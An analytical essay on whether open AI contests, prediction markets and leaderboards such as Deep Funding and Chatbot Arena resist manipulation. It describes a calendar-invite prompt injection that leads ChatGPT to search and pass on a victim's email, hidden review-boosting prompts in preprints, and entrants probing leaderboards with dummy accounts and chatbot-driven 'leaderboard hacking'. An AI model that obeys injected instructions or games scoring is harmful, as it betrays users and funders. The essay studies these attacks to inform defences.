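# Does competition among many AI submitters make manipulation harder or easier?

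## The question, and the ways an AI decision can be manipulated

An institution that wants AI to decide something, such as how to divide a grant budget, can either rely on one model's answers or open the task to outsiders. In an open system, anyone may enter a model, a fixed rule turns the entries into one result, and the people whose models do well earn money or influence. Model leaderboards, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets (where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens) are all open systems, and the idea of a prediction market is decades older than today's AI.

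People who favour the open form usually want security as well as accuracy. A single model is a single point of failure, because corrupting it is enough to corrupt the result. With many models, an attacker may have to steer several. But an open contest also admits people who enter only to steer it, some of them under several names. Manipulation here means changing a system's result other than by giving it better information. It is not obvious whether each additional competitor makes that harder or easier.

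### Buterin's warning and his alternative

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, argued for the open form in September 2025 in response to a demonstration by Eito Miyamura, founder of EdisonWatch. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* describes the demonstration. An attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation that contains instructions to ChatGPT. Even if the victim doesn't accept the invitation, ChatGPT reads the instructions when the victim later asks it to check the calendar, and may follow them by searching the victim's email and passing on what it finds.

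Buterin warned that if an AI allocates public money, applicants will insert a jailbreak (text written to make a model ignore its operators' rules) and a line such as "gimme all the money" wherever they can. He proposed instead an open market to which anyone can contribute a model. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls 'AI governance' a "bad idea"* adds that anyone can also trigger a spot check, in which a human jury evaluates a model.

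*Vitalik Buterin Warns Against 'Naive AI Governance,' Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative* (Richardson, 2025) quotes Buterin's two reasons for thinking an open market is more robust. The market contains a variety of models at any moment, so a trick that works on one may fail on another. It also gives submitters and outside speculators a financial motive to watch for faults and correct them quickly.

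Buterin had set out the general idea, which he called "info finance", in a November 2024 essay. The passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* defines it as a discipline in which you start "from a fact that you want to know" and then design a market to get that fact from the participants. He expected AI to make this practical for small questions. A human expert won't study a question in detail for a few hundred dollars of profit, but models are cheap enough to run that even a market with $10 of trading might produce a decent estimate.

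The same essay, Vitalik Buterin's *From prediction markets to info finance*, describes a scheme by the economist Robin Hanson for using a human procedure that a community trusts but finds slow and expensive, such as a jury. For each decision, the organisers open a market on what the jury would say if they convened it. In 99.99 percent of cases they never convene it and can reverse the trades. In the other 0.01 percent, chosen at random or by trading volume, the jury sits and its verdict settles the bets. The market price thus gives a cheap, continuously updated estimate of the jury's judgment. Buterin likened the market to an engine and the trusted, non-financial procedure to a steering wheel.

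Those proportions matter a good deal for manipulation. If the organisers choose markets for the jury at random and unwind the rest, a trader who would lose $10,000 for propping up a false price in a judged market can expect to lose only one dollar. The traders who might correct the price can expect to gain just as little. Sending the most heavily trated markets to the jury helps, since an attacker who has to trade a lot is then more likely to face a verdict. The essay's option of settling an unjudged market by whether its average price was nearer to 0 or to 1 looks worse, because a trader rich enough to hold the price up would also decide which side won.

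In the replies that ForkLog collected, Sreeram Kannan, founder of the Ethereum-based project EigenLayer, raised a more basic difficulty, which is that a market needs an outcome to settle on. An election produces a known winner, but the question of which project most deserved a grant may never have a correct answer. Appointing a jury solves this by treating its verdict as the correct answer. Submitters are then predicting the jury's opinion, and one who has worked out the jurors' prejudices can do as well as one who recognises good work.

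Buterin conceded most of this. "You always have to bootstrap from some ground truth signal that you trust," he wrote in a post quoted in AMBCrypto's *Why 'info finance' is the future, not 'AI governance,' per Vitalik Buterin*. He thought the signal should realistically come from a human jury assisted by language models. The proposal therefore still requires trust, but moves it from a model that handles every case to a jury that handles a few. Ethereum developers have since tried this in a grant contest called Deep Funding.

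Kannan also thought that developers would soon fix jailbreaks. He may be right about crude hidden commands. Buterin answered the general point, again in AMBCrypto, by saying that jailbreaking "is not a binary". A milder form is what he called "lower-grade goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. He compared it to a fraudster wearing a suit to look trustworthy. For example, an application padded with phrases that grading models happen to score highly contains no command for a filter to catch.

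### What an attacker can aim at

Suppose a foundation has $1 million to divide among 200 projects and holds an open contest. Twenty submitters (people or organisations that enter an AI model or its outputs) each propose a share for every project. An aggregation rule turns the twenty proposals into one. It might adopt the best scorer's proposal, take the average or the median, or, in a market, use the price. A judge decides which submission was right. Here the judge is a jury that studies ten of the projects carefully, and the foundation scores every submission on those ten, which is called a spot check. In other contests the judge may be a crowd of users or an event in the world. The payment here is a prize for the submitters who came closest to the jury. Some contests also require a stake, which is money that a participant puts behind a submission and can lose.

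An attacker has five ways in:

1. Through the material judged. An applicant hides instructions to the models in the application. Researchers have already done this to AI reviewers: Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden prompts asking for good reviews in 17 preprints (papers that had not yet gone through peer review) from 14 institutions in eight countries.
2. Through a biased submission. A submitter enters a model that is accurate on 199 projects and generous to the one the submitter owns. The jury has a 5 percent chance of picking that project for its sample of ten.
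3. Through fake identities. One person enters five models under five names, all of which favour the same project.
4. Through agreement among submitters. The owners of eleven of the twenty models, all real and separate people, rate one project highly and split its grant.
5. Through the judge. A submitter bribes a juror, or notices that the jurors favour famous projects and tunes a model to reward fame.

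In the hidden-instruction case every submitter may be perfectly honest. The attack comes from an applicant, who never enters the contest at all.

### What an extra competitor does to the cost

An attack is worth attempting when pG is greater than C, where G is the attacker's gain from changing the result, p is the probability of success, and C is the cost of the attempt, including any stake or prize the attacker forfeits. An extra competitor can change any of these three quantities.

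The hidden instruction takes only one line of text, so C is close to zero. Suppose a fair division would give the applicant's project $5,000, and each model has a 5 percent chance of following the instruction and awarding the project the whole $1 million. If the foundation relies on one model, the applicant can expect $54,750 on average. If it averages twenty models, typically one will follow the instruction, and the applicant again collects $54,750. Averaging over more models, even two hundred, makes the applicant's payout more predictable but doesn't change the expected gain.

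With the median, by contrast, the applicant gains almost nothing until about half the models fall for the line. If each model has a 5 percent chance of falling for it, that practically never happens when the models fail independently, but it happens one time in twenty when they all fail together. This is why correlated errors (the tendency of different models to be wrong on the same questions in the same way) matter so much. Buterin's argument from variety therefore holds for only some aggregation rules.

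His argument from incentives applies to the 5 percent itself. A submitter who notices the trick can enter a model that resists it and hope to outscore the rest. The resistant model earns nothing extra, though, unless the jury's sample includes at least one project that used the trick. In a market, the correction also requires people willing to bet against the going price. Buterin warned in the 2024 essay that if everyone believed the betting charts, anyone with money could move them and nobody would dare to bet against them.

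### Fake identities and Douceur's result

This arithmetic assumes that twenty submitters are twenty different parties. A Sybil attack violates this assumption because one party poses as many participants to gain influence or reward. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), the standard analysis, considers computer networks that give the same task to several machines to limit the harm a few hostile ones can do. This precaution fails if those machines are really one machine using several names.

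Douceur asked how a participant who knows the others only through their messages could tell them apart. Without a trusted authority, the only direct way for two parties to prove that they are distinct is to do something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard computational puzzles at the same time. Such a test only limits the number of identities a participant can present according to its resources, so an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest participant the system admits can present ten identities.

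The tests also have to be simultaneous. Otherwise an attacker can use the same computer to pass any number of them in turn. Letting accepted participants vouch for newcomers doesn't help either. If three endorsements are enough, a group that controls three accepted identities can admit as many more as it likes. Designers tend to state safety margins in identities, which makes the damage easy to underestimate. If each hostile participant runs ten identities, a system that can tolerate hostility from a third of its identities can tolerate it from only a thirtieth of its participants.

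Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible in a large system unless a central authority certifies identities, or unless participants meet conditions he considered unrealistic: having nearly equal resources and coordinating their checks. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that certification depends on a central body, which must make sure each party receives exactly one identity. A foundation that opened its contest to many models to remove a single point of failure may therefore create another in the body that certifies entrants.

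The other defence is to make each identity expensive. Suppose the foundation averages the submissions and an attacker enters fake models that give everything to one project. Five fakes are enough to take $204,000 against 20 honest entries, but the attacker needs fifty to take the same amount against 200. If identities are free, fifty fakes cost no more than five, so the extra competition doesn't help. If every entry carries a stake that the attacker is sure to forfeit, this attack loses money once the stake exceeds $39,800 in the small contest, or $3,980 in the large one. More honest entries therefore make the attack more expensive, roughly in proportion to their number, but only if each identity costs something. Either stake might also keep out many honest entrants.

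Ideally, a rule would be Sybil-proof, meaning that splitting into several identities brings no gain. Such rules exist, but they can have drawbacks. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem for measures of economic inequality. If two people own 10 units each and one of them splits the money into accounts of 9 and 1, the standard measures show inequality rising, although each person still owns 10 units. The paper proves that the only measures immune to this depend on total wealth alone, so they cannot tell an equal division from an unequal one. A contest faces a similar trade-off. Weighting each submission by its stake removes the gain from splitting, since ten stakes of $100 count the same as one of $1,000, but it gives the most influence to whoever has the most money.

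### Colluders and judges

Collusion means separate participants coordinating to gain at the expense of the system's purpose. Identity checks don't prevent it, because the colluders really are different people. More competitors make collusion harder, since each is one more person to recruit, who will want a share of the proceeds and might do better by exposing the scheme. But this only holds for submitters whose entries affect the result. If the aggregation rule uses only the three best scorers, then even in a field of five hundred, only three people may need to agree.

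Adding competitors does least to protect the judge. The same seven jurors may decide between twenty models or two thousand, and bribing four of them costs the same either way. Buterin's jurors would also have language models to help them. If a juror asks a chatbot to summarise an application, any text the applicant hid there goes into the chatbot too, so the hidden text that the open market was supposed to neutralise can still influence the jury.

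## Deep Funding: an open contest of AI models that allocates grants

Deep Funding, the contest in which Ethereum developers tried out Buterin's idea, divides grant money among the open-source software projects that Ethereum relies on. Outsiders submit AI models that predict how a jury would judge each project, and those predictions determine each project's share of the money. Gitcoin, a platform that runs regular grant rounds for open-source software, adopted the system for part of its 24th round (GG24).

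Gitcoin has mostly used quadratic funding, in which members of the public donate to projects and a matching pool tops up the donations. The formula favours many small donors over one large one, so a project can raise its match by splitting a donation among fake donors. The organisers' *GG24 Deep Funding Round Update* argues that a project caught doing this loses only its reputation, whereas a project that tries to inflate its own share in Deep Funding loses money to other traders, and that the attempt makes the system more resilient.

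### From pairs of projects to a division of money

Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, describe the system as a graph with Ethereum at the top and lines running to the projects it uses directly. Each of those projects has lines to its own dependencies, the other software it builds on. Each line's weight is a share of the credit, and the weights on the lines from any one project to its dependencies add up to 1. A project also has an originality score, the share of its credit that it keeps for its own work. Yeung and colleagues suggest that the programming language Solidity might score 0.8 and the Brave browser 0.2, because Brave's developers adapted it from Chromium.

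Nobody asks a juror to fill in the whole graph. A juror sees two projects, says which is more valuable to Ethereum and estimates by what factor. Suppose one juror rates A four times as valuable as B, and another rates B twice as valuable as C. The weights that fit both answers are in the ratio 8:2:1, or about 73, 18 and 9 percent. Real answers contradict one another, so the organisers look for the weights that come closest to all of them. They work with logarithms, which turn factors into differences:

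log wᵢ − log wⱼ ≈ log rᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights of two projects and rᵢⱼ is the factor a juror gave. The organisers fit the weights using Huber loss, which penalises small misfits by their square but large ones only in proportion to their size. This limits how far one extreme answer can shift the result.

Each submitter uploads a spreadsheet that gives every project a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The organisers have used two aggregation rules. In a contest, they score each entry against the jury's weights and adopt all the weights from the best entry. In a market, submitters bet on the weights, and the money is divided according to the prices.

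Adopting the best entry whole leaves its entrant some room to bias the result. The GG24 contest scored entries by adding up the absolute differences between their weights and the jury's. Moving 1 percent of the pool to a favoured project raises this total by at most 0.02, with up to 0.01 from that project and up to 0.01 from the others combined. An entrant who leads the runner-up by more than 0.02 could therefore divert $3,500 of a $350,000 pool and still win. Strong competitors shrink that lead, so extra competition makes this kind of manipulation harder.

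### The 2025 trial and the $350,000 round

The organisers ran a trial in 2025 with 45 projects. *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, the call for entries, offered $30,000 in prizes and another $20,000 for people who improved the contest's design. Expert jurors made about 700 comparisons. The organisers used these comparisons to score a contest with 30 entries and to settle a market in which traders staked over $10,000. The winning entry's weights determined how the funds were divided. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers put about $44,000 of their own money into the market so that traders would always have someone to trade with, and recovered about $38,000.

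The GG24 round has $350,000 to divide among 98 projects. To help choose them, the trial's winning model picked the top 80 of 201 candidates, and the organisers then removed those that broke the round's rules, which left 53. They added 44 projects from the trial and Deep Funding's own code repository. The winning model also supplied the opening prices for the market. A single model therefore screened the newcomers, and an applicant who could fool it would have entered the round however many traders joined the market later.

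At the time of the round update, model builders had placed only $1,500 in trades, or one dollar for every $233 in grants, although about 50 evaluators had supplied some 500 judgments. The organisers planned to settle the market at the end of Gitcoin's next round.

A prize contest on the data science platform Pond ran alongside the market and had three levels. Entrants submitted weights for the 98 projects in Level I, originality scores for them in Level II, and the division of credit among their dependencies in Level III.

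### Reading the answers off the leaderboard

Pond's public leaderboard scored each new submission against part of the jury's data, and the rest was held out for the final ranking. *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the organisers' call for write-ups, made a write-up a condition of every prize, so entrants have described in some detail how they used the leaderboard.

Some of it was ordinary tuning. One early entrant in that thread rated the projects by hand and then lowered a single parameter, which controls how much of the weight goes to the favourites, from 35 to 4, because every reduction improved the score. A chatbot can do this far more persistently. *Using AI-Guided Search in Deep Funding Level III* describes how the team Omniacs.DAO subscribed to ChatGPT and Grok and let them work on the contest. The chatbots proposed making small changes to a good submission, watching the score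 and keeping whatever helped. The team recognised this as a bit of leaderboard hacking and didn't stop it.

On Level II the team submitted random scores, then all zeros, all ones, all halves and alternating blocks. This "quickly exposed the back end scoring formula". If the score is the average absolute error, submitting all zeros returns the average of the hidden answers, say 0.77, and submitting all ones returns 0.23. Two results that add up to exactly 1 reveal the formula. The team then took a top score by entering 0.76 for every project, without assessing any of them.

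*Field Notebook* reports using the same trick. An all-zeros submission indicated that the hidden average was near 0.77, while the organisers' starting estimates averaged 0.51. Shifting those estimates upwards, without changing their order, cut the error from about 0.29 to 0.14. A more ambitious version, in which four AI raters reassessed every project, had a higher error, 0.18.

A patient entrant could even recover the jury's individual answers. If the public score averages over n projects, changing one entry from 0 to 1 changes the score by (1 − 2y)/n, where y is the jury's answer for that project. With 16 projects in the public score and a true answer of 0.8, the score falls by 0.0375. Changing the entry for a project outside the public set doesn't change the score, so the same test identifies which projects count. Testing 98 projects takes at most 99 submissions, if the leaderboard shows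 enough decimal places.

A limit on submissions per account slows this down only if each entrant has one account. The review committee in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* noted that Omniacs.DAO had experimented with dummy accounts during the 2025 trial, and another reviewer quoted a description of this as "Grey hatting for good". A dummy account is useful even if it never wins, because it lets its owner test more submissions against the leaderboard.

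On Level I, Omniacs.DAO began with weights that had an error of 0.3626. After a file that had accidentally lost its last rows scored surprisingly well, the team deliberately kept the weights of roughly the first 69 projects and set the rest to zero, which lowered the error to 0.3275. Raising the weights of eight language and security libraries then lowered it to 0.3263. The write-up concludes that the jury dislikes spreading credit over minor projects.

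Data released later suggests a more mundane explanation. On 3 June 2026 the organisers published the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 projects. Achankun, in *Deep Funding Contest Level I*, had spent three months reducing an error of 0.4297 to 0.2555. Achankun then copied the published weights and gave the other 48 projects almost no weight, which reduced the error to about 0.00000000005 and took first place. The public answer key therefore gave those 48 projects no weight. If most of the projects that Omniacs.DAO had cut were among those 48, cutting them would have improved the score regardless of what the jurors thought of them.

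Level III's public score had an even narrower base, resting on only three projects throughout the contest. Entrants had to divide credit among the dependencies of 83 projects, 3,677 pairs in all. Ash reports in *Deep Funding L3* making more than 50 submissions in about a month and getting stuck at an error of around 0.27. About a week before the end, the organisers released the answers for three projects. Ash added up one model's errors on those three, divided by three and got 0.4014, close to the model's leaderboard score of 0.4007.

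Ash used the answers to work out why earlier predictions had failed on those projects, and wrote the reasons into prompts for a language model. The public error fell to 0.0753. *Deep Funding Level III* reports that Anas copied the three sets of answers directly and confirmed that changing the predictions for other projects had no effect on the public score.

### What holdout data can and cannot repair

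Holdout data works well against copying. After the June release, wizofoz09 also copied the 50 published weights on Level I, but made a serious estimate for each of the other 48 projects. This entry and Achankun's were nearly tied on the public leaderboard, with negligible errors. Scoring them against hidden judgments on the 48 projects would immediately separate them. When Level I closed on 19 June 2026, wizofoz09 was third and still waiting for the final ranking.

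The 2025 trial did reach a final ranking. One model by the entrant kwachunling was in the provisional top ten but earned nothing on the hidden test set, which kwachunling attributed to overfitting, or learning the quirks of the known answers. A team that joined five hours before the deadline immediately took first place on the public leaderboard by fitting data that included the validation answers. Gasquez calculated in *Deepfunding Ethereum Challenge* that fitting the available comparisons directly would have put anyone in the public top three, although the method "doesn't generalize at all".

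But a hidden sample is only as reliable as the judgments in it. Gasquez studied 407 of the trial's comparisons, made by 37 jurors, and found that 252 of the 321 different pairings had each been seen by only one juror. Removing one juror, who had made 17 comparisons, changed the projects' weights by 34 percent on average, while removing any other changed them by less than 6 percent. The final winner may therefore depend on how that juror's answers are split between the public and hidden sets. The late-arriving team complained that the organisers' split was uneven. The rules promised the same proportions for every juror, but one juror had eight comparisons in the training set and two in the test set, while another's were divided about equally.

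Holdout data also can't remove a bias that the jurors share. Yeung and colleagues write the expected jury score as w + b, where w is a project's true weight and b is the jury's average bias. If a project deserves 3 percent and jurors overrate it by one percentage point, a model that predicts 4 percent will do best on both the public and the holdout data. They propose concealing who the jurors are, so that traders can't learn b and must bet on w. This secrecy is hard to maintain once the organisers publish hundreds of past judgments. In the trial, Allan Niemerg built a simulated persona for each juror. One reviewer called this "gaming the system", since the contest was supposed to value projects, but the committee liked the idea enough to award it a special $500 prize.

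### Why the organisers added stakes

A prize contest also favors builders who enter many models, even when the answers are hidden. A builder who enters ten different models gets ten chances at the prize and loses nothing on those that fail. Yeung and colleagues give this as one reason for moving to a market where submitters stake money on their predictions.

In the market for project weights, a trader pays $1 for a set of 98 tokens, one for each project. Once the jury has judged, each token pays out its project's weight, so the token for a project with a weight of 5 percent pays 5 cents. The weights add up to 1, so a full set pays back $1. A trader who expects a weight of 5 percent will buy the token at 3 cents, which pushes its price up. Influence depends on the amount of money staked, so extra accounts add none. Ten contradictory predictions also no longer give ten chances at a prize, because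 the trader pays for all of them and the losses offset the gains.

Traders can also bet on the few projects they know and ignore the rest. When judging originality, the jury looks at only some projects, and traders don't know in advance which. Yeung and colleagues compare this to a student who has to revise every topic because any may come up in the exam.

Stakes deter manipulation only if people risk their own money. According to the round update, Seer, which runs the market, gives trading credits to people who have performed well, who keep any profit and return whatever is left if they lose. A project owner with such credits could push up a price at Seer's expense. Someone who obtained credits under two names could bet them in opposite directions, keep the profit from one account and return what is left in the other, which would bring back the Sybil problem that stakes were meant to solve.

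*Deep Funding*, Gasquez's notes on the project, warns that the market may also deter good modellers, because early entry matters more than a good model. Once the first trader has corrected an obviously wrong opening price, little profit is left for the second. Prices also depend on how much of their own money the organisers put into the market. If they put in too much, trades barely move the prices and the opening estimates survive, but if they put in too little, small trades swing the prices wildly.

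### The price of a $7,000 manipulation

The organisers claim that manipulators merely enrich other traders, and we can test this with the organisers' own figures. In the round update's hypothetical example, a project has a weight of 10 percent, which entitles it to $35,000. Its true originality score is 80 percent, so it should keep $28,000 and pass $7,000 to its dependencies. Traders bet on originality with "UP" and "DOWN" tokens. If the jury's score is 80 percent, an UP token pays 80 cents and a DOWN token pays the remaining 20 cents.

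Suppose the project buys UP tokens until the price reaches 100 cents. It then keeps the whole $35,000, a gain of $7,000. If it buys evenly as the price rises from 80 to 100 cents, it pays an average of 90 cents for tokens worth 80 and loses 10 cents on each. The loss cancels the gain only if other traders sell it about 70,000 tokens. Those tokens would cost $63,000, 42 times the value of all the trades model builders had placed by the time of the update.

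If others sell it only 10,000 tokens, the project loses $1,000 on them and still comes out $6,000 ahead. The other traders collect that $1,000, so the organisers are right that they profit. But the $7,000 comes from the dependencies, which took no part in the trade, so the manipulator and the traders can both gain at the dependencies' expense.

The break-even point doesn't depend on how far the attacker moves the price. Let M be the grant money divided according to the price, and d how far the attacker moves the price. The attacker gains M × d and loses d/2 on each token, so the attack stops being profitable at 2M tokens, or two tokens for every dollar of grants. If a funder doubles the grants, other traders must be willing to sell twice as many tokens to keep manipulation unprofitable. Additional traders therefore make manipulation harder only to the extent that they bet against the false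 price.

They have a good reason to do so. A trader can pay $1 for a pair of UP and DOWN tokens, sell the UP token for 90 cents and keep the DOWN token, which has then cost 10 cents and will pay 20 cents. But the trader must notice the false price in time and be willing to wait for the jury. Gasquez's notes raise the possibility that a project will manipulate the market at the last minute, when nobody has time to respond. Yeung and colleagues would let anyone pay to have a jury check a suspicious weight, but the dependencies have less reason to act, because a project may have 70 of them and each would lose $100 on average.

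All of this assumes that the money follows the market price and not the jury's score. Under Gitcoin's rules for the round, it does, but the evaluators' or the operator's judgment may take precedence if they suspect manipulation. If they overrode half of all such attempts, the expected gain would fall to $3,500 and the break-even point to 35,000 tokens. If they overrode every attempt, the attack would lose money. Overriding prices would require them to tell a manipulated price from an unpopular but honest one, and participants would have to trust them to do it fairly.

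The calculation also assumes that the jury judges the project. In Yeung and colleagues' design, originality tokens pay out only for projects that the jury evaluates. If it doesn't evaluate a project, the tokens used to buy them are worthless too. As in Hanson's scheme, the attacker therefore loses money on a false price only if the jury evaluates the project. At the time of the update, jurors had made 50 originality judgments. Spread at random over 98 projects, these would have covered about 40 percent of them. With that chance of a judgment, the expected loss per token falls from 10 cents to 4, and others would have to sell about 175,000 tokens to make the attack unprofitable.

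### Using forecasts to check a vote

Gitcoin has also tried using prediction to check another way of allocating money. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* describes a contest in early 2025 in which data scientists had 36 hours to predict how the previous round, GG23, would divide $1.5 million in grants. They competed for $10,000 in prizes and submitted 11 valid models. The best model had an error of 0.016 and the worst 0.034, whereas random guessing usually gives about 0.04.

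The organisers suggest that such forecasts could expose fake donors. If a project receives far more than the models predicted, someone should investigate it. In a badly corrupted round, the operators could discard the vote and use the winning model's list. That possibility might discourage people from buying votes.

The forecasts are probably precise enough to catch only large frauds. If the 0.016 error is a share of the $1.5 million pool, it equals $24,000, so a project that gained $10,000 from fake donors would not stand out. The winning models also relied on features such as the amount each contributor gave in past rounds. A project that cheated in those rounds would have a high forecast, so cheating again would look normal. The forecasts would also cast suspicion on an honest project that suddenly became popular.

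The prizes reward people who predict the actual division of money, even if it has been manipulated. Someone planning to send fake donations to a project therefore has an advantage over the other entrants, who don't know about the plan. The retrospective acknowledges a different risk, that operators who can choose between several lists may choose the one that favours their associates.

### Twenty jurors and a committee of three

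Both the contest and the market depend on the jury. Niemerg took over collecting its judgments after the trial, as he describes in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. In the trial, jurors disagreed 40 percent of the time about which of two projects was more valuable, compared with 50 percent if they had tossed coins. If every juror had the same chance of picking the project that a large jury would prefer, a 40 percent disagreement rate would put that chance at about 72 percent.

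The jurors also exaggerated. In their median answer, one project was five times as valuable as the other, but the weights that best fitted all the answers implied a median ratio of 1.8. One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing Solidity programs. The fitted weights gave Solidity about a quarter of all the funding, a consequence the juror had no way of seeing. The choice of formula also matters. According to Gasquez's notes, the repository of Ethereum's improvement proposals received 30 percent in the pilot, which jurors did not find reasonable.

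Niemerg built a new application, Verdict, which showed summaries of each project and an answer suggested by an AI model. Anyone with an Ethereum Name Service name, a readable label for an Ethereum account, could take part. Buterin publicised the launch in December 2025. After about three months, some 50 people had logged in and roughly 20 had completed the process. Most of the data came from personal requests, and the best of it came from sessions where an organiser sat down with a project's maintainer. Niemerg concluded that the main obstacle was motivation, since experts are busy and were unpaid.

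The AI assistance made judging easier, but it also links the jury to the models it is supposed to judge. Niemerg based Verdict's suggestions on weights from Gasquez, a successful entrant in earlier contests, and told the language model to depart from them less than 10 percent of the time. For dependencies, Verdict fills in a full set of AI-generated weights, and maintainers typically correct four to seven of them. The organisers used the same kind of weights to set the market's opening prices. Anas guessed that most jurors would edit only a few values and based a contest entry on the pre-filled weights. If the AI undervalues a dependency and the maintainer doesn't notice, the mistake may end up in the jury's weights, the market's prices and the contest entries, and the entrants will score well for it.

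Anyone with a name can submit judgments, so one person could also pose as several jurors. A committee guards against this by reading individual judgments and accepting only those with strong reasons. According to the round update, the committee has three members, and any two of them can vote to add more. Two of the three came from the Dev Tools Guild, an association whose projects were among those carried over from the trial, and the third is one of the round's operators. The organisers call the arrangement a stopgap and admit that the committee "holds significant power".

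Niemerg proposes to solve the shortage of jurors by requiring each of the 98 projects to supply at least one juror before it can receive money. The people who know a project best would then help judge it, and those who benefit from the system would contribute to it. They would also have a financial stake in the answers. Verdict first asks jurors to choose the three projects they consider most valuable, and a maintainer may well choose their own.

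For originality, Verdict assigns each juror three projects at random, so a project's own juror has only about a 3 percent chance of judging it. Projects could still agree to rate one another generously, and with so few judgments, one generous juror might determine a project's score. Suppose the committee accepts a score of 100 percent for the project in the $7,000 example. Its UP tokens then pay a full dollar, so the project earns 10 cents on each one it bought, on top of the $7,000. Traders who bet against the false price lose their money, and the manipulator makes more when there are more of them.

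## Chatbot Arena: what entering many models does to a leaderboard

In Deep Funding's prize contest, a builder who entered ten models got ten chances at the prize. Large AI companies have used the same advantage on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models now called Arena. Researchers from several universities started it in 2023. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 every major lab used the leaderboard and Arena's paid evaluation service had revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

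### From votes to ranks

A visitor to the site types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Almost anyone can join the crowd of visitors who judge the models.

Arena can't rank models simply by the share of these battles they win, because some face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each model a strength β and assumes that

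P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

Arena finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes, then scales them so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a battle. A model with a 10-point lead wins only about 51.4 percent of battles, but that lead can span several places on the leaderboard. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary of the leaderboard, listed first place at 1527 points and third at 1513 on 23 November 2026. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth.

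Each score is also an estimate. After n votes, its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under code names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted these models for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using a script that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and prompted the models to identify themselves. Many of the answers included the maker's name. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images. The startup Reka had one, and the team found none from academic labs. These counts depend on the models' answers being correct, and the answers from 14 other models never identified a maker.

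A company could look at all its variants' scores, publish the best and withdraw the rest. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard, and tried this themselves. They entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

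A company that enters more variants also sees more of what voters ask. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3 percent came up again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on varying amounts of Arena data and tested it on 500 difficult prompts taken from the site. It beat a rival model 23.5 percent of the time with no Arena data and 49.9 percent of the time with 70 percent Arena data. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. The platform objected that an AI judge, not human voters, had decided those wins.

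### What an extra entry is worth

Suppose ten companies each enter one model, and the entries are independent and equally good, so each company has a 10 percent chance of coming first. If one company adds four more distinct, equally good models, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36 percent, and each rival's chance falls to about 7 percent. The advantage comes from entering more models than rivals do, so if all ten companies entered five each, every company's chance would return to 10 percent.

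The company must spend more to keep this advantage when it has more competitors. Against 19 rivals instead of nine, it would need about eleven entries to keep its 36 percent. But a company that has already trained a large model can produce variants of it much more cheaply than a newcomer can build a first model.

Reporting only the best result also inflates the score. By luck alone, the best of ten equally good variants will score, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. If each variant gets 3,000 votes, that is about 10 points, or about 13 for the best of 27. An extra 13 points would have moved the model ranked tenth on 23 November up to third.

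On Arena, each copy of a model collects its own votes. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that each identical copy therefore gives its producer another chance of a lucky rank. Copies add no such chance in a contest that scores every entry on the same answers, because they all get the same score.

### Luck or a better model

The platform, then called LMArena, disputed the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also said that any company may test as many variants as the system can handle, and that the scores of Cohere's identical copies differed by no more than chance would explain. That last point is true, but a company that publishes the better of two scores benefits from such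 chance differences.

LMArena was responding to a claimed gain of more than 100 points. The summary of Singh and colleagues' results mentions a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, but their simulation shows about 50 for twenty. The simulated variants also differ in quality, by an amount LMArena called arbitrary.

How much the variants differ resolves most of the disagreement between LMArena and Singh and colleagues. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a figure Singh and colleagues use in an example, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The highest-scoring of 27 variants will score about 42 points above the average. Roughly 4 of those points are luck and will disappear with new votes. The other 38 reflect voters' real preference for that variant. LMArena is right that most of a large gain must come from a better model, and Singh and colleagues are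 right that a competitor with one entry cannot select among variants in this way.

Voters' preferences may still differ from what the institution using the ranking wants. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators said it was "a positive thing" if testing helped models suit millions of people's preferences. The Llama 4 release tested that view. In another statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), the platform said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. The platform then added the downloadable version and tightened its rules.

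### Entering models that are meant to lose

An extra entry can also help another model without ranking highly itself. Suppose voters prefer B to A in 60 percent of their battles, but A beats a weaker model, C, 70 percent of the time, while B beats C only 60 percent of the time. If every pair meets equally often, A wins 55 percent of its battles overall and B wins 60 percent, so B ranks higher. If someone then enters two more copies of C, A's overall win rate rises to 62.5 percent and B's stays at 60. A now ranks higher, although voters still prefer B in direct battles between the two.

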